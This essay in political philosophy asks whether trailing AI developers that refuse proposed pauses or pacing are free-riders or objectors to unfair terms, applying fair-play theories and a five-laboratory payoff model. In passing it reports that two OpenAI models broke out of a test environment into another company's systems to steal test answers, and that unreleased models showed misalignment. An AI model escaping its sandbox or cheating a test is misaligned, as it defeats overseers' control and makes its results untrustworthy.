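# Trailing AI developers who reject safety restraint: free-riders or objectors to unfair terms?

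## The proposals for restraint and the complaint against them

In 2026 several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) began asking for a way to slow its development. Critics in industry, politics and the press replied that such limits would mostly protect the companies asking for them. The dispute concerns trailing developers, meaning the companies, laboratories and state programmes whose AI is behind the most capable. A trailing developer that refuses restraint may be a free-rider, which benefits from the safety that others' caution provides but won't take on a fair share of the burden. Or it may be an objector, which would contribute on fair terms but considers the terms on offer unfair. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both keep building.

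"Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few developers that build them. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions and says universities can hardly get access to state-of-the-art systems that grew out of their own research.

### What Anthropic and the laboratories' staff proposed

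Anthropic made its proposal on 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor. They did not think the industry had reached that point or was bound to. But they reported that the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. They worried that small faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

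Favaro and Clark asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" rather than a halt. Anthropic expected to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Checking is the hard part because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead.

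In the paper's most important sentence for trailing developers, Favaro and Clark warn that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up." That is a reasonable fear about reckless developers, but it leaves open what a careful developer that happens to be behind may do while the leaders wait, and how far behind a developer must be before it no longer counts as "near" the frontier. Much of the later dispute is about these two questions.

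The second proposal came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The signers asked the US government to back international work on technical means and forms of governance that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought that leaving this out allowed people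 who believe a slowdown would be premature to sign.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the experts' reason for going to a government: a company that slows alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the laboratories want a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players may be better off if all hold back, yet each has reason to press on whatever the others do.

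The number of signers grew over the first week. Stan reported 1,134 on the first day, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 1,324 on 2 August. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped shape its language.

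Where the signers worked matters more here than how many there were. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the first day's list, which has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from all other employers combined. A few of those 18 worked at young companies well behind the leaders, including John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Still, the request concerned the pace of a worldwide technology and came overwhelmingly from people at four large American companies. By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, the signers made up only about a tenth of Anthropic's workforce and 3% of OpenAI's.

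Firmer proposals followed. Amodei called for an actual slowdown in September, and OpenAI's leaders suggested agreed limits on capability in November. But by then the complaint against all these proposals had taken shape.

### The complaint about the ladder

The complaint is that the leading developers got ahead without limits and now want limits on further progress. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, collected hostile reactions to the July statement and summed up one group of them as "incumbents pulling up the ladder behind them, dressed as safety". The policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous that the country's two leading laboratories should ask the government to promote global constraints on the whole sector. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner used the same image, saying Anthropic was trying to "pull the ladder up" on newer firms. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration,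 called it regulatory capture, and Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reported much the same charge from Chinese analysts.

The ladder image comes from the German economist Friedrich List. *The National System of Political Economy* (1841) argued that Britain had built up its industry behind tariffs and shipping laws and then, once no one could compete with it, preached free trade to everyone else, like a climber who reaches the top and kicks away the ladder. The Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang took up the phrase in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), which argued that most of today's rich countries had used tariffs and subsidies while catching up, and later pressed poor countries to do without them. Britain could follow free trade too, but List objected that the same rule affects a country with established factories differently from a country without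 them. That objection carries over to AI. The analogy fails on safety, because a German tariff put no British lives at risk, whereas the whole case for restraint in AI is that one developer's carelessness could harm everybody.

Critics often combine the ladder complaint with a charge of hypocrisy. The most common objection in the newsletter's collection was that the signers wanted the government to make them do what they could do on their own. The two charges fit together badly, because a leading company that stopped alone would lose its lead to a rival instead of protecting it. Favaro and Clark had already conceded that one laboratory could pause immediately, but argued that this would change who the front-runner is and accomplish little else.

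Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observed that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share listing only days before its June paper. The filing may help explain the paper's timing, but it doesn't show whether a verified pause would be unfair to those behind, because a company can propose fair limits for selfish reasons or unfair ones sincerely. The simplest version of the complaint also fits poorly with the events of summer 2026, when the restraint that governments applied fell on the leading developers. According to Nolan, export controls led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

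### Five kinds of restraint

"Slowing AI" can mean at least five different policies, and an objection that is sound against one may have no force against another.

Limits on training or pace restrict how powerful a model a developer may build or how quickly its models may improve. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running enormous amounts of data through specialised computers. A regulator could cap the computing power used in a training run, or the rate at which capability rises from one model to the next. A pause is the extreme case, in which the permitted rate is zero. The June paper and the July statement both concern limits on training or pace.

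Pre-release testing rules let developers train whatever models they like but require an evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that would make evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, mandatory. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute concluded that the requirement would restrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The leading developers disagree about how heavy such duties should be. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them.

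Limits on open weights concern how a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights. A closed model stays on its developer's computers and customers send it requests, whereas anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Amodei argues for treating open-weight models with more suspicion because the developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse after release. Supporters of open weights value this loss of control because it means no single company decides who uses the model or how. Possible limits range from extra testing to a ban, and Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban.

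Denying chips restricts access to the advanced processors that frontier training needs in very large numbers. Governments can do this through export controls, which are laws that forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. According to ORF America, the United States introduced a series of such controls on AI between October 2022 and December 2024, aimed mainly at China. Export controls don't need the target country's agreement, so it has nothing to refuse, but it may well remember them when it is invited to join a pause.

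Bans on distillation stop developers from training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. This method costs far less than reaching the same ability independently. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has said that his office regards Chinese distillation of American models as intellectual property theft. In an open letter that Willison describes, 235 companies defended distillation as a common way to improve and evaluate models, and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Advocates of open models fear that a ban would in practice also restrict models whose developers never copied anyone.

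These policies restrict different developers. A cap on the most powerful training runs restricts the leaders first. A ban on distilling from stronger models does not restrict the developer of the strongest model, and American chip controls are meant to keep American companies supplied. In his September essay, Amodei called for a slower pace among the leading laboratories together with continued chip controls on China and stronger measures against distillation. A Chinese laboratory could accept the slower pace and object to the rest, but a critic who considers only its refusal of the whole package will miss that partial agreement.

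### Who is holding back, and what they could lose

Four groups attract the accusation of holding back while others take care.

Start-ups and trailing Western companies could lose their chance to compete at the frontier if limits or compliance costs take effect before they reach it. Open-weight developers could lose their whole method of publishing, because they cannot comply with a rule that requires developers to be able to withdraw a model. Chinese laboratories stand to lose advanced chips and the use of American models' outputs, and with them the prospect of catching up. States without frontier AI, most of them in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific), could lose the ability to adapt or build models for their own needs. CSIS's *An Open Door* says they see such dependence as "a new cycle of digital colonialism".

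The groups overlap, so a rule aimed at one can affect another. According to Lawfare, Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A restriction on open weights aimed at Chinese laboratories would also affect both governments.

Those in the lead also decline restraint. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US, which was ahead, could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He used a predicted Chinese refusal to justify an American one. If every party may reason this way, the charge of free-riding applies to all of them or to none.

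Judging a particular refusal requires asking whether the terms are unfair to the party refusing them, which depends on the kind of restraint and on what that party would give up. It also requires asking whether the unfairness explains or excuses the refusal. If a company would reject any limit, unfairness is not its reason for rejecting these limits, even if they are unfair. And a laboratory with a legitimate grievance about chips may still have no good reason to release a dangerous model untested.

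## What makes a refusal free-riding

Anyone who calls a developer a free-rider is accusing it of unfairness and needs a standard of fairness to support the accusation. One such standard is the principle of fair play, which holds that people who benefit from a fair cooperative scheme owe its other members their share of the burden. Philosophers developed it mainly to explain why citizens should obey the law. The principle's defenders disagree about its exact conditions, and whether a trailing AI developer is free-riding depends on who is right about some of them.

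### The principle and its conditions

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the first concise statement in 1955. When people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their liberty, he wrote, those who obey the rules "have a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". Hart required only that a person had benefited, not that the enterprise was just or that the person wanted anything from it.

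Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, quotes the stricter version that the political philosopher John Rawls published in 1964. It applies to a scheme that is just, mutually beneficial, and dependent on nearly everyone's cooperation. Cooperating must require each person to make some sacrifice or give up some liberty, and a person who doesn't cooperate must still be able to share in the benefits. Anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme has a duty to do their part.

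Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, first published 1971), reduced this to two conditions. The institution must be just, or as just as one can reasonably expect in the circumstances, and the person must have "voluntarily accepted the benefits of the arrangement" or used the opportunities it offers. Rawls had by then given up using the principle to explain why ordinary citizens should obey the law, because it was unclear what they had done that counted as accepting the benefits.

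Simmons focused mainly on whether a person accepts a benefit, which means either trying to get it and succeeding, or taking it willingly and knowingly. His example is Jones, who angrily refuses to support a new neighbourhood well but goes there every night to take water. Jones is a free-rider even though he never consented to the scheme. People have to fetch water from a well, whereas police patrols are what Simmons calls an "open" benefit, which people can avoid only by moving away. In his view, those who merely receive an open benefit owe nothing for it. He also dropped the requirement that the whole scheme be just, and suggested that each person's burden should be proportionate to the benefit they get.

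This reading protects the principle from Robert Nozick's objection that nobody can put others in debt by pressing benefits on them. But it also makes it almost impossible to free-ride on something like national defence.

Richard Arneson's 1982 version, quoted in Cullity's *Moral Free Riding* (1995), avoids that result. It covers nonexcludable goods, which nobody can supply to some members of a group and withhold from the rest. The good must be worth its cost to each recipient, the division of burdens must be fair, and it must be impractical to win people's cooperation with private rewards. Recipients must also accept the good voluntarily, unless voluntary acceptance is impossible. *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness* (Arneson 2011) gives the example of farmers who take turns guarding their valley against bandits. A farmer who never stands guard is safer whether he likes it or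 not, so it makes little sense to ask whether he accepted the safety.

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, reached a similar result by considering how much the good matters. Nozick's examples involved minor goods, such as neighbours taking turns entertaining the street over loudspeakers. Some goods, such as physical security, are necessary to an acceptable life for everyone. Klosko thought people lose the usual right to choose whether to cooperate in providing these goods if the good is worth the effort and the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly.

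Cullity sets three conditions of his own. Taking part must leave the person better off than having neither the benefit nor the cost. Treating all comparable demands as binding too must not leave practically everyone worse off. And the person must not be raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme. The second condition deals with a case in which elves repair a man's shoes unasked and then send him a bill. If people had to pay for every unsolicited service that was worth its price, commerce would become so inefficient that nearly everyone would be poorer. A fisherman who keeps polluting a lake while everyone else stops and pays to clean it has no such defence, and Cullity judges him unfair even though he protests that he is only "going on as I always have done".

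Together these accounts yield a checklist. A refusal is free-riding only if all five conditions hold:

1. A cooperative scheme is running.
2. It yields a benefit worth its cost to the refuser.
3. The refuser accepts that benefit, or receives it where nobody could decline it.
4. The scheme shares its burdens fairly.
5. The refuser does not pay its share.

### Proposals and schemes in force

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates two situations that the word "free-rider" tends to blur. In one, some people produce a good and others enjoy it without contributing. In the other, everyone waits for someone else and nobody produces the good. The incentives are the same, but only the first is free-riding. No scheme of restraint existed when trailing developers rejected Anthropic's June proposal or the July statement, or when Scott Bessent ruled out a pause for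 the US government, so none of these refusals took anything from anybody.

A refusal of this kind can still be wrong. Rawls describes a separate duty to "further just arrangements not yet established" when people can do so without too great a burden on themselves. They have this duty whether or not they have accepted anything. A developer that blocked a fair and undemanding agreement on pacing would fail in it. But the duty weakens as the burden grows, and it applies only to just arrangements. Someone who accuses a trailing developer of failing in this duty has to show that the proposal was fair, and can't rely on the resentment people feel towards a cheat.

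A developer can become a free-rider without changing its conduct. Suppose four of five laboratories adopt a common limit, and the fifth, which had declined to join, carries on as before. The fifth now benefits from the others' restraint. Its initial refusal does not protect it from the charge of free-riding, just as Jones's protests at the neighbourhood meeting did not entitle him to the water.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

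The most difficult real case so far is OpenAI's unilateral pause of some of its model work in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" risk level in its safety framework. Sam Altman also said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing various degrees of misalignment, behaviour that goes against their intended goals. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. NPR (2026) described OpenAI's pause as a slowdown in developing its most advanced models, and Axios noted that neither company was stopping.

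If OpenAI's pause made an accident less likely, Anthropic and every trailing developer became a little safer without contributing anything. That did not make them free-riders, because the pause was not a cooperative scheme. Simmons holds that a scheme requires a common plan or purpose, and OpenAI was applying its own framework to its own models. It set no terms for other developers, so they had no share to contribute. OpenAI also had private reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause.

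The elves' bill suggests another reason. If a company's decision to pause obliged its rivals to pause too, any company could impose duties on its competitors whenever it liked, using a threshold it had written itself. Almost everyone would be worse off as a result. Arneson would add that the benefit is a gift if the provider could have negotiated beforehand and chose not to. He thinks negotiation is usually impractical for public goods, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the July statement and could presumably have tried to negotiate.

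Pauses like this one could still develop into a scheme. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing is less about a fixed delay than about laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars. Several companies might adopt similar bars, each holding back the models that failed and counting on the others to do the same. Arneson thinks such a practice may count as cooperation before its participants call it that, if they would accept the description once someone pointed it out. A developer that relied on the others' caution while releasing models that failed the common bar would then be open to the charge of free-riding. The US government's voluntary review of new models is closer to a scheme than OpenAI's pause was, since it covers more than one company. But the government had not published the details, so outsiders could not judge whether the terms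 shared the burden fairly.

### Lower risk and the chance to catch up

When the leaders restrain themselves, a trailing developer faces a lower risk of catastrophe, as everyone does, and also gets a chance to catch up.

The restraint is meant to lower risk, and no one can exclude a developer from that benefit. Lower risk is also a form of physical security, Klosko's clearest example of a good that everyone needs. Whether it is worth what a developer gives up is less certain, because people disagree about how large the risk is and how much a given limit would reduce it. A developer that considers the danger imaginary will deny that it benefits. Arneson argues that a person who benefits without contributing acts wrongly even if mistaken beliefs keep them from recognizing the benefit, though they may not be to blame. Klosko's standard is whether there are strong, reasonable grounds for thinking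 the good essential. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, a developer can hardly claim that there is no risk to others, but it may still reasonably doubt that a particular pause would reduce that risk by much.

One of Cullity's refinements, which excludes any benefit that depends on other people's failure to comply, could help some refusers. For example, a partly observed ban on models that can find flaws in software might be safe only because a few developers ignore it and use such models to repair the flaws. A developer accused of free-riding on those who complied could answer that it owes more to the developers who broke the rule.

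On Simmons's account, a developer that merely receives the added safety owes nothing for it. In his example, a tenant named Willie enjoys a tidy neighbourhood but refuses to help maintain it because he thinks the benefit is not worth the work. The neighbours would call Willie a free-rider. Simmons compares him with a salesman who works in the same streets all day and enjoys them just as much. Nobody could seriously order the salesman to do the gardening, and Willie differs from him only in that the neighbourhood council voted to make tenants members. By this reasoning, the leading developers could not bind a laboratory abroad by declaring it part of their scheme.

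Cullity asks what deliberately taking a benefit adds to the unfairness. He starts with a woman who rides without paying on a bus that relies on passengers' honesty, which most people consider unfair. Her intention to ride can't be what makes it unfair, because paying passengers intend to ride too. An intention to ride without paying can't be the reason either, because she may have boarded meaning to pay and changed her mind when no conductor appeared. The remaining explanation is that she depends on other people's willingness to pay while refusing to pay herself, which is equally true of someone who never asked for the benefit.

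Cullity's account seems better for AI safety. No laboratory can decline a lower risk of catastrophe, so if every obligation required accepting the benefit, few developers could ever free-ride on others' caution, however fair the scheme or serious the danger. In practice, the two accounts will often lead to the same conclusion. A company that calls the risk serious, wants its rivals to hold back and thinks the burden of restraint reasonable takes the benefit willingly and knowingly, which is enough on Simmons's account.

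A pause also gives trailing developers a chance to catch up, but Cullity counts only the benefits that a scheme's members aim to produce. If a fisherman finds treasure inside a fish from the cleaner lake, the treasure has no bearing on whether he is being unfair, because nobody cleaned the lake to find treasure. Similarly, the leaders in a pause do not hold back so that others can draw level, and Anthropic's June paper treated that prospect as a danger. So a developer's better competitive position is no evidence that it owes the leaders anything.

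Whether a trailing laboratory is free-riding depends largely on where the rule sets the limit. If an agreement caps training at the present frontier, a laboratory that builds up to the cap is complying, and its catching up is ordinary competition even if the leaders dislike it. If it exceeds the cap while the leaders keep to it, it free-rides on the lower risk that their restraint produces. Someone who dodges a bus fare may leave nobody noticeably worse off, but a developer that overtakes its rivals because they kept to the limit puts them at a disadvantage, which can fairly be called exploitation.

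A laboratory that denounces a pause and then sets out to profit from it behaves much like Jones at the well. It receives the safety benefits without seeking them, but it has to work for a lead by obtaining chips, training models and finding customers. The parallel is imperfect because the neighbours dug the well for its water, while no company restrains itself in order to give away market share.

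An agreement could instead freeze every developer at its current level, so that any catching up would be a breach. But such a freeze would burden a company two years behind very differently from a company at the front, and refusing to join is free-riding only if the agreement divides the burdens fairly.

### Five laboratories

A small example shows how the division of burdens affects the charge of free-riding. Suppose five laboratories are deciding whether to restrain themselves. Each gains 4 units for every laboratory that does so, including itself, and loses 10 if it restrains itself. If all five join, each gains 20 and loses 10, for a net gain of 10. If one refuses, it gains 16 from the other four and loses nothing, while each of them gains 16 and loses 10, for a net gain of 6.

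This is a prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory gains 4 from its own restraint but gives up 10, and if all five refuse for that reason, they all end with nothing. A laboratory that restrains itself alone, which was roughly OpenAI's position in August, loses 6 overall while each of the others gains 4.

The lone refuser among these five laboratories is a free-rider. It would net 10 by joining, compared with 0 if there were no scheme, and its burden would be the same as everyone else's. It would get 16 by refusing, but that doesn't excuse it, since every other laboratory could make the same excuse. Cullity's test of whether a benefit is worth the burden compares receiving the benefit and contributing with doing neither, so the 10 should be compared with 0 rather than 16.

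Now suppose restraint costs the fifth laboratory 25, perhaps because its investors will leave if it stops growing before it has an established product. If it joins, it gains 20 and loses 25, for a net of minus 5. The benefit is no longer worth the cost to this laboratory, so it can refuse without free-riding, even though it still collects 16. But the other four can each pay it 2.5 to join, which raises its net to 5. Each of the four then nets 7.5, which is less than 10 but more than the 6 it would have without the fifth laboratory. The fifth laboratory would still get 16 by refusing, but it could no longer justify refusal by saying that joining would leave it with a net loss.

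| Arrangement | Each of the four | Fifth laboratory | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory restrains itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five join at a cost of 10 each | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Four join and the fifth refuses | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| All five join, at a cost of 25 to the fifth | 10 | −5 | 35 |
| The same, with each of the four paying the fifth 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 35 |
| Four join; the fifth keeps building and pays each of them 2 | 8 | 8 | 40 |

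Under the last arrangement, the fifth laboratory has a better response than a flat refusal. Its restraint is worth 20 to the group, 4 for each laboratory, but it loses 25 by holding back, so the five together are worse off when it joins. It could propose to keep building and pay the others 2 each, which would leave each of the five with 8, more than any of them gets under the compensated pause. The laboratory would be contributing if it made this offer and kept to it, but free-riding if it only complained of the waste.

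The four also need some way to check the fifth laboratory's figures. If restraint really cost it only 10 and it persuaded the four to make the same payments, it would net 20. Some treaties have used payments to bring in poorer countries, which faced the same temptation to overstate their costs.

The arithmetic assumes that every laboratory's restraint adds the same amount of safety, which may not be true of AI. If a single unrestrained laboratory could cause a catastrophe by itself, the other four would get little in return for their 10. The refuser would then be undermining the scheme, which may well be worse than free-riding on it. On the other hand, restraint by a laboratory that is years behind may add almost no safety.

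### What counts as paying

Simmons and Arneson disagree about whether it is unfair to withhold a contribution that would do no good. Simmons imagines a community that forbids watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the members watered. He thinks a member who waters anyway is still unfair to those who comply. Arneson holds that where compliance would burden a person and help nobody, enjoying the benefit without contributing is not unfair.

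Arneson seems right about a laboratory whose next model will be weaker than models already in public use, because halting that model would protect hardly anyone. But the exemption is temporary, since the laboratory's models will improve, and it has a strong incentive to keep calling them harmless. The exemption also doesn't cover duties that are useful at the laboratory's current level, such as testing before release.

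A developer can also do its share in a different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes contributing resources to a joint effort from limiting one's own conduct, as with pollution, and a fair scheme for AI could call for both. In August Anthropic's position was that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might otherwise require a pause. If so, it had achieved the purpose of a pause by other means, and a scheme that accepted only a halt would have demanded more than Anthropic's share. But it is difficult to check whether safeguards work this well. Freedman told Axios that how long and how robust the companies' efforts are depends partly on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

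Showing that a developer is free-riding does not establish who may force it to stop. Cullity thinks the fishermen may call the holdout unfair but must leave it to the police to make him pay, because nearly everyone would be worse off if people enforced their own complaints. Arneson thinks any moral obligation may in principle be enforced by proportionate means, although private people give up much of their right to do so where a state functions adequately. The states competing in AI have no police force above them. If a government withheld chips from a foreign laboratory for refusing a pause designed by the government's own companies, it would be enforcing its own complaint. Cullity's argument counts against this. Arneson's view is more permissive, provided that the penalty is proportionate and the pause was fair to begin with.

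## When unfair terms excuse refusal, and what they do not excuse

A developer that calls the terms of restraint unfair may mean that it gives up too much for what it gets, that others set the terms without it, or that the scheme makes an unjust lead permanent. Each complaint needs its own evidence and remedy, and none excuses everything a developer might do after refusing.

### Unfair shares, unfair procedure and an unfair starting point

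Suppose a pause forbids new models but lets companies keep selling existing ones. The leaders keep their income, while a start-up a year from its first product has to pay its staff out of savings, so the same rule burdens it much more heavily. On Cullity's account, the costs that count in such a complaint are the payment itself and any others for which the scheme's members owe a good reason or compensation. If cleaning up the lake makes the water unsafe for a fisherman's family to drink, he can hold that against the scheme. A fare-dodger who is later run over by a bus can't cite her injuries to show that the fare was too high. Likewise, the start-up can count the sales it loses because of the pause, but not its losses from an unrelated lawsuit. Lighter duties or compensation would answer its complaint.

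Terms can also be unfair because of how they were set. Suppose four laboratories and one government agree on what should trigger a pause, then send the finished text to a laboratory in another country to sign. Even if the trigger is sensible, the fifth laboratory had no chance to dispute it and will have no vote when the others revise it. In *Globalization, Disobedience, and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Leslie Green interprets the anti-globalization protests partly as a complaint of this kind. The trade unionists at Seattle were protesting against job losses and sweatshops, but Green thinks the movement was also rebelling against a failure of political authority. Settling that complaint requires a vote, or at least a hearing and reasons for the decision, rather than money.

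Arneson gives procedure less weight. He thinks anyone may start a cooperative scheme without a special licence. He seems right about starting one, since farmers who organize a watch against bandits don't need the whole valley's permission. His view is less convincing once the organizers can also rewrite the rules and punish people who break them.

A scheme can divide its burdens equally, give everyone a vote and still freeze an unfair starting point. Suppose a treaty holds every developer to the computing power it used last year. A developer that is behind because a rival's government withheld chips from it would have to stay behind. One that is behind only because it started late or spent its money badly has not been wronged, and can't expect the others to wait. To object fairly to the starting point, a developer has to show either that someone wrongly put it behind or that the freeze would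 make a temporary gap permanent. Giving the treaty an expiry date, or letting developers that are behind grow to a common ceiling, would resolve much of this complaint.

### How unfair is too unfair?

The five-laboratory example can show how the main views differ. Each laboratory receives 20 units of benefit if all five join, and a fair burden is 10 each. In a slightly unfair scheme, the fifth laboratory bears 12 and the others 9.5 each. In a grossly unfair scheme, the fifth bears 18 and the others 8 each. The total burden is 50 in both. The fifth laboratory still gains 8 under the first scheme and 2 under the second, so it can complain only about how the burden is divided.

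Rawls judges the scheme as a whole. In his view nobody can owe fair play to unjust institutions, or at least to those that "exceed the limits of tolerable injustice", but he does not define those limits. Within them, he thinks members of a nearly just society normally have a duty to follow unjust rules as well as just ones. The fifth laboratory would therefore owe all 12 units in the slightly unfair scheme. It would owe nothing in the grossly unfair one if 18 units is beyond the limit. In that case, somewhere between 12 and 18, a small increase in the requirement would reduce what the laboratory owes from the full amount to nothing.

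Rawls's reason for tolerating minor injustice also assumes a shared constitution. People accept majority rule, although majorities make mistakes, because no workable procedure would always decide in their favour and having no procedure would be worse. In return, the burden of injustice should fall more or less evenly on different groups in the long run, and no single hardship should be too heavy. Rawls doubts that the duty to comply holds for "permanent minorities that have suffered from injustice for many years". Developers in different countries have no common legislature. A trailing developer that has no vote, or is always outvoted, has little reason to expect later mistakes to favour it.

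Simmons could find no good argument for requiring the whole scheme to be just. A scheme with immoral ends can apparently still create obligations, since even the members of a criminal conspiracy seem to owe one another fair play, though they have strong reasons to abandon the conspiracy. Simmons accepts that it would be unfair to demand full cooperation from someone who gets less than a fair share, but points out that this protects only the member whom the scheme treats badly. The four laboratories that gain from overcharging the fifth should not be able to cite the overcharge as their own reason for leaving.

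He would instead match each member's burden to the benefit it accepts. All five laboratories receive 20 units, so each one that takes them willingly owes 10. A laboratory that received only 10 units would owe 5. Members whom a scheme treats unfairly may also decline its benefits and owe nothing, and they have a duty to oppose it.

On a third view, an overcharged member still owes the fair part of the charge. Cullity supports something close to this for benefits that people choose to take. A person who takes a time-share holiday can't then refuse to pay because the scheme overcharges other members, and a person whom it overcharges can't use that as a reason to pay nothing. Cullity is stricter than the third view, because he thinks a person who knew the price beforehand is too late to dispute even the amount.

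Cullity holds that when nobody can decline a benefit, a legitimate moral objection can make it fair to refuse to contribute. He does not distinguish between refusing the unfair part of a demand and refusing all of it, but his account of free-riding suggests this distinction. On that account, free-riders act unfairly because they give themselves preferential treatment. A laboratory that contributes its fair share of 10 when the scheme requires 18 does not do this. But if it contributes nothing, it avoids a burden it would bear under any fair division.

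| View | What the fifth laboratory owes if charged 12 | What it owes if charged 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | 12, if the scheme is nearly just | Nothing under fair play, if the injustice is intolerable |
| Simmons | 10 if it willingly takes the benefit, otherwise nothing | The same, with a stronger reason to oppose the scheme |
| The fair part only | 10 | 10 |

The third view seems right about gross unfairness. Slight unfairness is different if the laboratory had a real say, because nobody can measure these burdens exactly and honest negotiators might put the fair figure anywhere from 9 to 12. Rawls treats a majority's decision as "practically authoritative" when it falls within the range that reasonable legislators could favour. His duty of civility also forbids using an arrangement's faults as "a too ready excuse" for not complying. If every laboratory could deduct whatever it considered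 excessive, most would deduct something. So a laboratory with a vote should bear the 12 and argue for a correction. A laboratory without a vote has less reason to bear the extra 2, but it is still obliged to bear 10.

Some burdens are hard to divide. A laboratory can pay part of a fee or run some of the tests, but it can't partly withhold a model's weights. It might instead offer something of similar value, such as money for monitoring. Whether such a substitute is enough is disputed. Tosi, in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (2018), responds to the argument that people who benefit from a scheme can play fair without following its rules. Following the rules matters most when members need to see one another doing the same thing, as in a verified pause.

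Unfair terms fully excuse a developer's refusal only when no part of the burden would be fair for it to carry. This may be the case if joining would leave the developer worse off than having no scheme and nobody will compensate it, if the supposed safety scheme is really a cartel that reduces no risk, or if the scheme blocks a much better one. Arneson holds that a scheme must be "good enough" to create obligations, and that one standing in the way of a significantly superior scheme is harmful. A treaty that ruled out renegotiation for twenty years might fail to create obligations for this reason.

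Otherwise, unfair terms only partly excuse refusal, and what they excuse depends on the complaint. A developer that had no say in the rule may deny that the others have the right to fine it or hold it to a stricter limit, but it still has good reason to observe the existing limit if that limit is fair. A developer that started at an unfair disadvantage may reject a permanent freeze, but its disadvantage gives it no reason to reject safety tests, which needn't freeze anyone's position.

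### Five marks of an objector

Goodin (2005), in *Toward an International Rule of Law*, asked how to distinguish a state that wants to change customary international law from one that merely breaks it. The question arises because customary law grows out of what states do, and the only way to propose an amendment to it is to break it. A state that wants to change the law acts openly, accepts the legal consequences and is willing to be held to the same rules as everyone else. Five similar signs can help outsiders recognize an objector to AI restraint.

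An objector can name terms it would accept, and they should be definite enough for others to meet, such as "We will stop if every laboratory within a year of the frontier stops and inspectors can check." A statement like "we support a more inclusive process" is too vague. A free-rider can pose as an objector by demanding terms it knows nobody will grant, or by adding a new condition whenever the others meet an old one. Its successive demands are useful evidence, but the best test is to grant the terms and see whether it signs. When Scott Bessent said the US could not pause because the Chinese wouldn't, he implied that a verified Chinese pause would change matters, but he did not commit the US government to joining one.

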